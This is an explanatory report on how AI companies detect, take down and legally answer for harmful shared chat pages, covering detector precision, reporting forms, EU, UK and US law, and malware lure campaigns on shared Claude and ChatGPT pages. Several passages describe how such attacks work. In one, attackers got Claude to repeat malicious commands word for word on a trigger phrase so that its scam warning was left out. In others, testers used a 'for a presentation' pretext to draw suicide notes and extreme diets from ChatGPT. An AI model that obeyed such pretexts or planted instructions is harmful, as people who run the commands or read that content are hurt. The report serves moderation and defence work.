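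precision = (recall × share of bad pages) ÷ (recall × share of bad pages + false-positive rate × share of acceptable pages)

The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes.

| Pages that break the rules | Recall | False-positive rate | Bad pages flagged | Acceptable pages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 2% | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 2% | 5,000 | 19,900 | 20% |
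| 0.5% | 90% | 0.1% | 4,500 | 995 | 82% |
| 0.05% | 90% | 0.1% | 450 | about 1,000 | 31% |

Catching every bad page barely improves precision, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises it to 82%, because acceptable pages far outnumber bad ones. Precision is much lower for rare harms. In the last row, where bad pages are ten times rarer, more than two-thirds of the pages the same detector flags are acceptable.

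Precision determines how much review work is left for people. At two minutes a page, the 24,400 flags in the first row would take about 813 hours to review, and the 5,495 in the third row about 183. If the company skips the review, precision also determines how many people have an acceptable page removed.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 of them were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200 abusive ones. Its precision would be about 38%, compared with 20% for the old tool, which fits OpenAI's estimate that an image flagged by the new classifier was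 about twice as likely to show abuse.

Early users of the classifier got varied results. At fal, a company that hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a company may confirm a violation without banning anyone. The classifier's precision also depends on how common abuse is on a service, so neither figure predicts how well it would do on ChatGPT's share pages.

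Outsiders can't do this calculation for OpenAI's text detector because OpenAI published neither its precision nor its false-positive rate. In its report for 2024, OpenAI announced a 42% improvement on a combined measure of precision and recall, but without a starting point, readers can't tell how accurate the detector is. It improved in 98% of the languages OpenAI tested, which is encouraging for share pages, since more than a third of the ShareChat conversations weren't in English.

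A company can also run a second detector on the pages the first one flags. Suppose a reasoning model checks the 24,400 flagged pages in the first row of the table and correctly classifies 95% of the bad pages and 95% of the acceptable ones. It would flag 4,275 bad pages and 995 acceptable ones, so precision would rise to 81%, but it would miss another 225 bad pages. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the two detectors would tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both might well misclassify a realistic ransom note in a crime novel.

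### Fiction, research and quoted abuse

A false-positive rate is an average, and some people's pages are much more likely than others to set off a detector. Suppose 10,000 of the 995,000 acceptable pages are crime stories, research on extremism or requests for help with abusive messages. At a rate of 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags 995 pages, and 900 of them could plausibly come from this small group. The company could then truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even though its detector wrongly flagged 9% of the pages in this group and only about 0.01% of the other acceptable pages.

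Quoted abuse is especially hard to classify. Someone who has received threats might paste them into ChatGPT, ask in her next message whether to go to the police, and then share the conversation with her sister. A detector that checks each message separately would flag the first as a threat. Checking the whole conversation is much more likely to give the right result, because her question makes it clear that she is the victim.

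In the ShareChat results, conversations with more toxic user messages also tended to have more toxic answers on all five platforms. Some of the chatbots may have been imitating hostile users, but a writer who pastes in a violent scene and asks for the next one would produce the same pattern.

When a ChatGPT user shares only a single answer, the context is harder to recover. For example, a villain's threatening letter looks worse if the page leaves out the user's request for a chapter of a novel. OpenAI could look at the rest of the conversation, which other readers can't see, but that would mean examining private messages because of a page that might be harmless.

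Context doesn't always make content acceptable. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company bans even fictional sexual stories about minors. Working instructions for a weapon would also remain useful to an attacker if a character in a story recited them. A company therefore has to set a separate threshold for each kind of harm. It can reasonably hide a suspected abuse image until someone has looked at it, as OpenAI does, but if it hid every page containing a violent threat, many of the affected users would be novelists and victims.

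### Reports from readers

Readers can supply context that detectors miss. For example, a supplier knows whether an invoice issued in its name is fake, and a person accused of something in a shared chat knows whether the accusation is false.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's shared pages on the web have a "Report conversation" option at the top. Users can also report a GPT or a single conversation they had with it. Gemini's shared pages have a similar button below the headline. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* describes a button on the shared page and a separate form. At xAI, anyone can report an intimate image without an account, which matters because the person pictured may never have used Grok.

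Reports work best for pages that many strangers see. Most people who open an unlisted page got the link from the person who shared it, and a group swapping jailbreaks has no reason to report its own pages. Victims of a scam may not realise what happened until later, if at all. Security firms find some of the pages that nobody reports by looking for malicious pages themselves.

Somebody at the company must then read the reports. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to send them to a monitored queue with enough information for a reviewer to make a decision. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, its reviewers sometimes find a different violation from the one the reader chose, and they act on the one they found.

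The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested OpenAI's reporting form in September 2025. Its researchers created a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. When the chatbot did not answer readily, they sometimes said the material was for a presentation. The answers included fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets.

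On 17 September, the researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one and then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records only one reply, which arrived after seven days and didn't identify which report it was about. A real teenager couldn't have known whether anyone had read the other 19.

The test is weaker evidence of what OpenAI did with the reports, because CCDH counted replies and a reviewer can act on a report without replying. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act*, last updated in July 2026, says the company aims to finish reviews within 10 business days and to contact people only if it needs more information or has something to add. If OpenAI already worked this way in September 2025, it could have reviewed all 20 reports within CCDH's two weeks and still sent very few replies. It may also have handled the reports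 together, since they all came from one account on one day and concerned only two conversations.

The reported answers were in private chats, so there was no public page for OpenAI to take down. To test how OpenAI moderates share links, researchers would have to publish pages that break the rules, report them from other accounts and record when each page stopped loading. They would also need to leave some pages unreported to find out how many OpenAI's own scanning catches.

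## Deciding on a takedown and answering for it

After reading a flagged page, a reviewer has to decide whether it breaks a rule and what to do about it. According to OpenAI's transparency report for 2024, its staff first compare the content with the company's terms and policies. If it passes, and someone has alleged that it is illegal, they assess it under the applicable law. All the moderation OpenAI did on its own initiative in the EU that year was based on its terms. Because the terms already ban a lot of illegal content, the law has more effect on how a company must treat people who report pages and people whose pages are removed than on which pages it removes.

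### From a warning to a report to the authorities

OpenAI describes its range of measures more fully than most AI companies, and the other hosts have broadly similar options.

| Measure | What it achieves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the user | Gives them a chance to stop | The page stays up |
| Prevent sharing | Stops the page before anyone opens it | The user can still post a screenshot elsewhere |
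| Disable the link | Cuts off everyone who has the address | Saved copies remain |
| Restrict a custom chatbot | Hides it from the store, or from everyone except its maker | A bot hidden only from the store may still work for people with the link |
| Limit or close the account | Stops the user from publishing more from it | The user also loses harmless uses |
| Report to authorities | Lets someone investigate the person | A mistaken report is very hard to undo |

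A warning suits a minor first violation. OpenAI's software keeps a history of each account's violations and sends warnings automatically, and a user can lose access to one service or the whole account for repeated misuse. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* describes a warning as "a notice, not an immediate suspension". A warning alone doesn't help a person whose address is on a shared page, so a moderator would also have to take stronger action.

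Preventing a chat from being shared is the gentlest measure that keeps harmful material off the web. The user keeps the conversation, and nobody else sees it. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says the company may do this when its automated tools find a problem in the prompt or the answer. But a novelist whose villain triggers these tools loses the ability to share without having published anything.

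OpenAI can restrict a custom GPT at three levels, by keeping it off the store's home page, removing it from the store, or blocking everyone except its maker from using it. The maker can then edit the GPT to remove the problem or appeal within the product. This is sensible because the fault is often in one sentence of the instructions. A shared conversation is harder to fix because the user can't rewrite what the model said.

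Closing an account makes sense when the problem is the person rather than a single output, for example when someone publishes a new fake invoice each time the last one is taken down. In its report for 2024, OpenAI reserved closure for egregious violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material or repeatedly uploading other banned content. People usually review the individual violations that can lead to closure, and OpenAI generally lets users appeal to a human reviewer.

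Companies have much less discretion over reports to authorities. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, and EU law requires hosts to alert the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. For most other violations, handing over a user's conversation would be out of proportion to the harm.

### A jailbreak shared as evidence

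Suppose a security researcher gets ChatGPT to write a working program that steals passwords from a browser. She shares the conversation and links to it from a blog post about the flaw. The shared page shows the wording that got past the model's safety training, followed by the complete program.

OpenAI could give her a warning whatever her intentions, because it lists attempts to bypass its safeguards as grounds for a warning. But the program would stay online, and she would have a warning on her account for exposing a flaw that OpenAI presumably wants to know about.

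Her motive matters much less to what OpenAI does with the page than to how it treats her, because a thief can copy the program from a researcher's page as easily as from another thief's. OpenAI also can't easily check her motive. Anyone can write "for research" at the top of a conversation, just as CCDH's testers told ChatGPT that their questions were for a presentation.

The best choice here is probably to disable the link, explain why, and leave her account alone. She could still describe the flaw on her blog without including the program. But her readers would lose the page on OpenAI's own site that supported her claim, so OpenAI should keep a copy in case she appeals.

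Different facts would call for a different response. If the jailbreak had only gotten the model to insult a politician, the page would be nearly harmless and OpenAI could leave it up. If she had built the jailbreak into a custom GPT, visitors could use it to make new attack programs, and OpenAI should restrict access to her. If the model had produced sexual material involving children, OpenAI would have to remove and report it, even if she was doing research. If she published a new attack program every week after several warnings, closing her account would be reasonable.

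### What EU law requires of a host

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out a procedure called notice and action, in which outsiders report illegal content and the host must assess the report and respond. If someone reported the researcher's page, it would work as follows:

1. The person gives the page's exact address, explains why the content is illegal, and normally adds a name and email address.
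2. The host confirms that it has received the notice. It must then decide carefully and without undue delay, but the Act sets no fixed number of hours.
3. The host tells the person who complained what it decided. If it restricts the page, it must also give the researcher its reasons, including the facts, the law or company rule it relied on, whether software was involved, and how she can challenge the decision.
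4. Either side can complain about the decision free of charge for at least six months. Software alone may not decide the complaint. If the complaint fails, they can go to an independent dispute body, and a court remains open to them throughout.

The first three steps apply to hosting services in general. The fourth applies only to online platforms, which are hosts that also spread users' material to the public. The Act exempts most small companies from this fourth step. The duty to give reasons also covers removals under a company's own rules, so OpenAI can't avoid it by citing its terms.

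OpenAI has an appeals process and a form for reporting illegal content, which is described in its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. But its general page on moderation is vaguer than the Act. OpenAI writes there that it "may notify" users of its reasons and will tell people "as appropriate" whether their report led to action, while the Act normally requires hosts to do both. The page covers users worldwide, so it may describe OpenAI's practice outside the EU.

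The 19 missing replies in CCDH's test of OpenAI's reporting form could breach the duty to reply, even if OpenAI reviewed every report. That depends on whether the Act treats ChatGPT as the host of its own answers in a private chat, and lawyers disagree about this.

### Whether a chatbot is a hosting service

The DSA defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by a user, at that user's request. A blog host fits this definition because the blogger writes the text. In a chat, the user writes the prompt and the model writes the answer. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that this puts models like the one behind ChatGPT outside the definition. They also drew on a ruling by the EU's top court that a company can lose a host's legal protection if it stops being neutral, for instance by promoting its users' content. A company whose model writes the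 content is even less neutral than one that promotes it.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept that the answers don't meet the definition but argue that the prompts do, because users provide them and expect to find them in their history later. They consider custom GPTs the clearest case, since the maker uploads instructions and files so that OpenAI will keep them.

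Share links fall somewhere in between. A user who selects "Create link" asks OpenAI to store a snapshot, which is a much more explicit request than in an ordinary chat. Someone who pasted the same answer into a blog would count as having provided it to the blog's host, even though a model wrote it. One could argue that the same applies to sharing it through OpenAI. The counterargument is that the answer never left OpenAI's servers and the user only chose who could read it. The first view seems more convincing for a page that exists only because the user asked for it, but Lorente and Gardhouse don't discuss this.

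Lorente and Gardhouse do discuss whether share links would make ChatGPT an online platform, which would trigger the right to complain. To count as an online platform under the Act, a service must make information easily accessible to a potentially unlimited number of people. They conclude that share links don't meet this requirement, because ChatGPT has no public directory or feed where users could search for them, but that most custom GPTs do. This was a reasonable reading of ChatGPT's links in February 2026, but it wouldn't fit the Grok chats that xAI had left open to search engines, the conversations that ChatGPT users had made discoverable in 2025, or a ChatGPT Site open to everyone on the internet.

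OpenAI could also rely on an exception for services in which public sharing is a minor feature that can't work without the main service. Most ChatGPT users probably come to chat, and a share link is of little use without a chat to share.

The classification affects liability as well as procedure. Under the protection known as safe harbour, a host is generally not liable for its users' illegal material if it doesn't know about the material and acts quickly once it does. If the model's answer counts as OpenAI's own material, OpenAI can't rely on safe harbour for that answer. A company may therefore want to count as a host when somebody sues it over a page, but be less willing to accept a host's duties when somebody demands a reply to a notice.

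OpenAI has already accepted some of the duties in practice. Its report for 2025 covers notices under the rule for hosts and complaints under the rule for platforms. But the report doesn't settle the status of a shared chat, because it covers ChatGPT together with GPTs and a developer forum, which are easier to classify.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to meet the extra obligations, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's search feature far exceeded the threshold, averaging about 185.6 million monthly users in the six months to the end of September 2026,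 up from 120.4 million a year earlier.

The extra duties concern OpenAI's systems more than individual pages. OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, and pay for an independent audit every year. It must also publish two moderation reports a year and keep a public archive of advertisements, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

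The Commission's announcement doesn't mention shared conversations, and commentators disagree about how far the designation extends beyond search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) takes the narrow view, citing Politico's reporting. On this view, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Stan adds that designating ChatGPT as a platform would have implied that the model's output is other people's material, and so offered OpenAI safe harbour. That is correct but incomplete, because any host can claim safe harbour for material its users provided, with or without a designation.

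Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the decision more broadly. They note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the Act requires companies to assess "related systems" as well as the designated service. The chat function could be one of these systems. Their comparison with Snapchat shows the limits of this argument, though, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging.

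The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and OpenAI didn't contest the description. Almost a year earlier, in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the legal scholar Joan Barata had objected to this approach because only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. A shared conversation, for example, may contain an answer based on a web search, but the person who opens the link isn't searching for anything.

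So the designation doesn't clearly cover shared conversations, though the Commission could still look at them indirectly. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, the Commission can now examine how ChatGPT works and, where applicable, any related system. It could ask, for instance, whether people use share links to spread illegal answers. The designation makes little difference to someone who wants a particular page removed, because the right to a decision on a notice depends on whether OpenAI hosts the page.

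### Britain and the United States

Who wrote the answer mostly doesn't matter under the UK's Online Safety Act. The Act covers services on which users can come across material that other users have generated, uploaded or shared, and it counts content a user makes with an automated tool as that user's own. In November 2024 Ofcom, the regulator, wrote in an open letter that a chatbot service is covered if users can share its text, images or videos with other users. A service with share links seems to fit that description well.

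A service of this kind must assess the risk of illegal content, remove it swiftly once the company knows about it, and run a complaints procedure. If children are likely to use the service, it must also protect them from some legal material, such as content that encourages self-harm. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It supervises companies' systems and doesn't rule on individual complaints, so a person who wants one page removed has to persuade the company.

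People in the UK can complain to OpenAI about a specific page, and they can also complain that the company isn't meeting its duties under the Act or has used automated detection in ways its terms don't allow. If a classifier keeps removing a novelist's harmless pages, the novelist could use the last type of complaint to challenge the detector itself.

The US Take It Down Act is much narrower and stricter. It covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know of. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement of good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection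 agency, enforces the rule.

The Act mainly covers services that are open to the public and primarily provide a forum for user-generated content. Meta's feed of AI videos probably qualifies. A chatbot that people mostly use in private might not, even if it hosts millions of share links. OpenAI generally aims to review reports within 10 business days, which would be far too slow for a page the Act covers.

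Someone who finds a fake nude of herself on a covered service can therefore point to a deadline that doesn't cover victims of a fake invoice on the same service. The difference is partly justified, because a moderator can usually see that an image is intimate, and the person in it knows whether she agreed to its publication. Judging an invoice or an accusation often takes outside evidence. The Act also gives the poster no right to reply before an image comes down, and it protects platforms from liability if they remove lawful material in good faith.

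### What the companies disclose

OpenAI received no orders from EU member states to remove illegal content or hand over information in 2025, according to the cover letter of its report for that year. It received none in 2024 either. These figures cover only formal orders under the DSA. Between January and June 2026, OpenAI counted 620 government requests for non-content user data, 146 for data that included content, and 28 emergency requests. These requests were about users, not about taking pages down.

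OpenAI publishes a spreadsheet of figures on notices, its own moderation actions, response times and complaints. Some of the counting rules, which are explained in the cover letter, could easily mislead readers. If OpenAI disables a link and closes the account behind it, that counts as two actions. OpenAI also lists warnings under suspension of the service, although a user who gets one can keep using it. Adding up the suspensions would therefore overstate how many people OpenAI had cut off.

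The response times also need careful reading. A median of "0 hours" means that OpenAI typically acted within half an hour. For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each contains. Suppose one subcategory has 900 reports with a median of 2 hours, and another has 10 reports with a median of 100 hours. The category's figure would be 51 hours, even though OpenAI handled about half of all the reports within roughly 2 hours.

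OpenAI's report covers five services: ChatGPT Search, ChatGPT, GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. It doesn't list shared links separately, so a disabled link most likely counts as a restriction within ChatGPT. OpenAI sorts its actions by type of violation, method of detection and type of restriction, none of which would separate a shared chat from other ChatGPT content. OpenAI could fix this by adding a row for how many share links people reported, how many it disabled, how long it took and how many it restored on appeal.

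An ordinary web host can report more clearly because it mostly does one thing. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, published how many illegal-content notices it received in the second half of 2025, how many led to action, and the median time taken. It also separates removals for breaking its own guidelines from removals for illegality. It used no automated tools to handle these notices, which probably wouldn't be practical for a company that receives far more of them, but the same reporting format would work for share links.

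The other AI companies' figures are no easier to apply to published chats. The overview of Anthropic's DSA report gives no figures. Google's report for the first half of 2025 gives figures for government orders concerning its designated services, which then included Search and YouTube but not Gemini. The Commission has also designated Facebook, Instagram and X, so Meta and X must report on those networks twice a year, but the networks' totals wouldn't show how many Grok links or Meta AI videos were removed.

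OpenAI's twice-yearly reports may help a little. The European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* collects such reports from designated services, and those for Microsoft's search engine Bing go back to October 2023. More frequent reports would make a sudden rise in complaints easier to spot, but only if OpenAI counted shared pages separately.

### Remove first or decide first

A company can hide a flagged page at once and review it afterwards, or leave it up until someone has decided. The better choice depends on how likely the page is to be harmful and on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the page is harmful, H the harm it would do if it stayed up during the review, and W the harm of hiding an acceptable page for the same period. Hiding first is better if

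p × H > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W ÷ (H + W).

If leaving up a fake bank login page is 20 times as harmful as wrongly hiding a real one, the company should hide any such page that has more than about a 5% chance of being fake. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. For a news article or a victim's request for help, where a wrongful removal might do four times as much damage as a delay, the threshold is 80%. A detector whose flags are right only 18% of the time, like the one in the earlier example, would justify hiding suspected login pages but not content with a 50% or 80% threshold.

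The strongest reason to remove pages quickly is that an appeal can restore a page but can't reverse a theft or the exposure of someone's home address. OpenAI's temporary removal of suspected child abuse images follows this logic.

Hosts also have good reasons to remove too much. Under the DSA, a host can be liable if it doesn't act on a sufficiently clear notice, while a wrongful removal usually only annoys a user. A company embarrassed by a shared chat, for example, could exploit this by reporting the chat as defamatory and hoping that a busy reviewer disables the link. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who submit manifestly unfounded notices, but a merely weak complaint probably wouldn't count.

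Appeals correct some of these mistakes, but only for people who notice that their link has stopped working and think an appeal is worth the trouble. A low number of appeals therefore doesn't prove that a company's decisions are accurate. Telling users which rule they supposedly broke helps them explain why the page was acceptable. It can also help a scammer adjust the next page, and the DSA doesn't require companies to give reasons for removing deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

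Faster review reduces the conflict, because both H and W shrink when the decision takes an hour instead of two weeks. A company could immediately hide pages that look like scams or intimate images and have someone check them the same day. It could leave stories, research and accusations up until a reviewer has read them, unless they contain something directly usable, like the researcher's program. Taking her page down for a few hours would do her readers very little harm, provided someone at the company reviewed her appeal.

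## How fast harmful pages come down: malware lures on Claude and ChatGPT

AI companies rarely publish how long a harmful page stayed online. Malware campaigns are the best-documented cases, because security firms investigate them and sometimes record when a page came down and how many people had opened it by then. Like Pluto Security, these firms sell protection, so their counts are more trustworthy than their descriptions of how serious a threat is.

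### From a search advertisement to a stolen password

Most of the campaigns worked in roughly the same way:

1. The attacker publishes a page on Claude or ChatGPT that looks like an installation guide, a support chat or a download page.
2. The attacker buys an advertisement on Google or Bing for searches such as "claude download". The ad leads to a real claude.ai or chatgpt.com address.
3. Someone clicks on the ad, perhaps checks the address, and finds that it is genuine.
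4. The page tells them to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac program for typed commands, or to press a download button that leads to another website.
5. They install an infostealer, a type of malware that collects saved passwords, browser data and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

Security researchers call the version with the pasted command ClickFix. It avoids some of the usual warnings because the Mac's built-in check on downloaded programs doesn't inspect commands the user enters. The page's address is also genuine, so the long-standing advice to check the address before trusting a page leads people to trust a malicious one.

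### December 2025: shared ChatGPT and Grok chats

On 5 December 2025, the security firm Huntress investigated a Mac that was sending its owner's data to criminals. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* traces the infection to a Google search for "Clear disk space on macOS". Two shared conversations, one on ChatGPT and one on Grok, appeared near the top of the results with friendly advice on cleaning up a Mac. The owner opened the ChatGPT conversation and ran the command in it. Huntress got similar results when it reworded the search, so the attackers were probably targeting a range of related common questions.

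Huntress thought the attackers had manipulated Google's ranking. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) and Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* attribute the placement to ads. Ads probably explain at least some of the placement, since Sophos, another security firm, also found sponsored links to shared ChatGPT chats that month.

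The best figures on reach come from the attackers' own counters, which Sophos was able to query. In the campaign it studied, the chats sent readers to fake installation pages that counted every visitor who pressed "copy" on the malicious command. Sophos' *進化する悪意*, a report in Japanese, gives totals of 3,512 on 15 December and 18,100 three days later. On 20 December the attackers registered five more domains, which collected more than 23,000 clicks. Some people will have copied the command without running it, but a click on "copy" is still much closer to an infection than a page view is.

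Neither Huntress nor Sophos recorded when OpenAI or xAI removed the chats. The December campaigns therefore give an idea of how many people such a page can reach, but not of how fast it comes down.

### February 2026: Claude artifacts

In February the attackers targeted people searching for Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software on Macs. Google ads led to public artifacts on claude.ai that copied the official instructions but replaced the command. Homebrew's users are often programmers, whose computers may hold the keys to their employers' systems.

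AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* is the original source for this campaign. One artifact had about 10,000 visits when AdGuard, which makes ad blockers, began monitoring it on 11 February, and roughly 21,000 when Anthropic removed it. A second had about 4,300, for a combined total of around 25,000. Articles about the campaign may give different numbers because their counts were taken at different times. All the figures come from the view counters on the pages, and AdGuard couldn't tell how many visitors ran the command.

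This case also has the clearest takedown time. AdGuard reported the first artifact immediately after discovering it, and Anthropic removed it 16 hours later. If the counter was at about 10,000 when AdGuard sent the report, more than half of the visits came during those 16 hours. The second artifact was still online when AdGuard published its findings.

By 13 February the attackers were using the same trick on the note-taking service Evernote.

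### April to June 2026: shared Claude chats

In the longest campaign on record, attackers started on 8 April by advertising fake download pages for Claude and other programming tools, mostly on GitLab Pages, a free web-hosting service. On 6 May they began sending people to shared chats on claude.ai, and from 21 May all the activity Trend Micro observed was there. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* covers the campaign until 14 June and reports 106 malicious hostnames and over 2,000 victims.

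Both numbers describe the whole campaign, and most of it had nothing to do with Claude's servers. Of the 106 hostnames, 92 were on GitLab Pages. Trend Micro divides the traffic into six waves, which add up to 2,530 visits:

| Period | Visits | Of these, through claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April to 5 May (four waves) | 1,899 | None reported |
| 6 to 14 May | 294 | 289 |
| 21 May to 14 June | 337 | 337 |
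| Total | 2,530 | 626 |

About a quarter of the "victims" came through Claude. Trend Micro counted visits to the pages and doesn't give the number of infected computers. Its count covers only the traffic it could observe, so the true number of visits is probably higher.

Trend Micro plausibly calls the move to claude.ai a dangerous escalation, because security software has no suspicious domain to block, but its figures don't show that the move brought in more people. The campaign drew about 68 visits a day in its first four weeks and about 18 a day through Claude afterwards. The attackers may have spent less on ads, or a larger share of visitors may have fallen for the trick once the address was genuine.

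The attackers also spread their traffic over many links. Trend Micro saw at least 45 different shared chats in the first Claude wave and at least 61 in the second, and the busiest one it mentions had only 55 visits. In February, removing a single artifact took down a page with 21,000 visits. In these two waves, a moderator would have had to find dozens of chats to make much difference, and the attackers could replace each one in minutes.

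Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the chats after Trend Micro notified it, but Trend Micro doesn't say when either happened. On 10 May the security engineer Berk Albayrak described one of the malicious chats on LinkedIn, and the news site Bleeping Computer found another the same day. *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026), published on 15 May by Moonlock, which makes security software for Macs, reports that the chats were still online. A LinkedIn post isn't a report to Anthropic, so these five days may reflect how long Anthropic took to notice the chats more than how long it took to act on a complaint.

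Another campaign ran from 12 to 19 June, using 22 Google ad campaigns and a Claude account named "Apple Support", according to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Abuse Shared Claude Chats and Google Ads*. The security firm Zscaler found the campaign and reported it to Anthropic, and the chats are no longer accessible. The same people may have run both campaigns, since both spread the same infostealer and posed as Apple's support staff.

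### A fake outage on ChatGPT

ChatGPT had a similar problem in May, with a more polished page. *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026) describes a shared page on chatgpt.com that looked like an error message, saying the website was too busy and inviting visitors to download the desktop app. The attacker had used ChatGPT's ability to display web code as a finished page, and the only signs of this were two small buttons at the top, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT". The download button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another domain, which supplied the malware.

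Customers of Push Security, where Maharaj works, were still encountering the page when he published his findings on 29 May. He gives no view count and doesn't mention a response from OpenAI.

### July 2026: a fake Claude download page

On 21 July, people who searched Bing for the Claude desktop app began to see an ad for another public artifact, this time a copy of Anthropic's download page. Its button led, through a domain the attackers had registered in May, to a Windows program containing SectopRAT, which steals passwords and lets an attacker control the computer. Securonix's *FakeAgent* dates the infections to 21 and 22 July and says that Huntress reported the artifact to Anthropic and that it had been removed by the time Huntress published its analysis on 22 July. By then the artifact had more than 7,100 views, a figure IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026) also gives.

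Huntress found the malware at 29 organisations. This counts only the infections it could see, so 29 is a minimum, and dividing it by 7,100 wouldn't give a meaningful success rate for the attackers.

Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* reports that infections from the download site continued through August, even after the artifact had been removed. Anthropic didn't control that site, and the attackers could send people to it from any other page.

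### What a faster takedown would have saved

Suppose the July artifact was online for 48 hours and its 7,100 views were spread evenly. That makes about 148 views an hour. If Anthropic had removed it after 6 hours, about 890 people would have seen it, and the removal would have prevented about 6,200 views. In general, if a page would otherwise get V views over T hours, removing it after t hours prevents

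V × (1 − t ÷ T)

With removal after 16 hours, the figure falls to about 4,700.

The 48 hours are an assumption, because Huntress observed the campaign on two calendar days and the published accounts don't include the hour when the artifact went online or disappeared. If it was up for only 30 hours, removing it after 6 hours would have prevented about 5,700 views.

Real traffic is also uneven. It depends on when the attackers start the ads and how much they spend, when people in the targeted countries are awake, and whether the search engine stops the ads. The first wave that Trend Micro recorded averaged about 126 visits a day but had 192 on the third day. The "copy" clicks that Sophos counted in December rose by more than 14,000 in three days. If 60% of the July artifact's views came in the first 6 hours, removing it at the six-hour mark would have prevented only about 2,800 views. If the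 attackers began with a small test and only 2% of the views came in that time, removing it would have prevented almost 7,000.

How long a harmful page stays up depends on how soon somebody notices it and how soon the company acts on the report. Anthropic's 16 hours in February cover only the time the company took to act after a report. Fake software pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stayed up from 2 February until Huntress reported them on 10 February, according to VPN Central's *Bing AI pointed users to fake OpenClaw GitHub repos*. That period includes the time before anyone noticed the pages, so it doesn't show that GitHub handles complaints more slowly than Anthropic.

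Sixteen hours is well within the 10 business days in which OpenAI generally aims to review reports, but it is slow for a page that may be getting hundreds of visits an hour. A company could reasonably put malware reports in a separate queue, particularly those from known security firms.

Search engines can also cut off traffic to malicious chats by stopping the ads that link to them. When Moonlock checked in mid-May, the Google ads seemed to have stopped while the chats were still up. A malicious chat that nobody advertises probably gets few visitors, but a new ad can send people to it again, so the AI company still has to remove it.

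### Why the model can't prevent this

Much of the text in these lures would be acceptable in a private chat. Homebrew also officially instructs users to paste in a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. A model that refused to write such commands would be less useful to many programmers, and from the wording alone it couldn't easily distinguish a genuine download address from one that criminals registered the day before.

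The attacker can also write the text and have the model repeat it. IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (2025) explains that the instructions then look as though the AI had produced them. To try this, Moonlock's staff opened a Claude account with just an email address, named it "Apple Support", and asked Claude to repeat the malicious instructions word for word. Claude did so but added a scam warning at the end. Anthropic's system still created a public link when Moonlock pressed Share. The criminals seem to have avoided the warning by telling Claude to remember the text and repeat it exactly when it received a certain phrase.

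In Moonlock's test, the model identified the scam, but its warning triggered nothing in the sharing process. Anthropic could hold a chat for review if Claude has called part of it a scam, though this would also delay people who want to share a suspicious email to warn their relatives.

The fake ChatGPT outage page would be harder to catch this way because it contained only an error message and a link. The malware was on another website, which showed real visitors the download page but sent an automated scanner to an unrelated technology company's site, so software that followed the link might have found nothing wrong. A person, though, would probably have been suspicious of an OpenAI error message that an ordinary user had published.

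### Whether the responses worked

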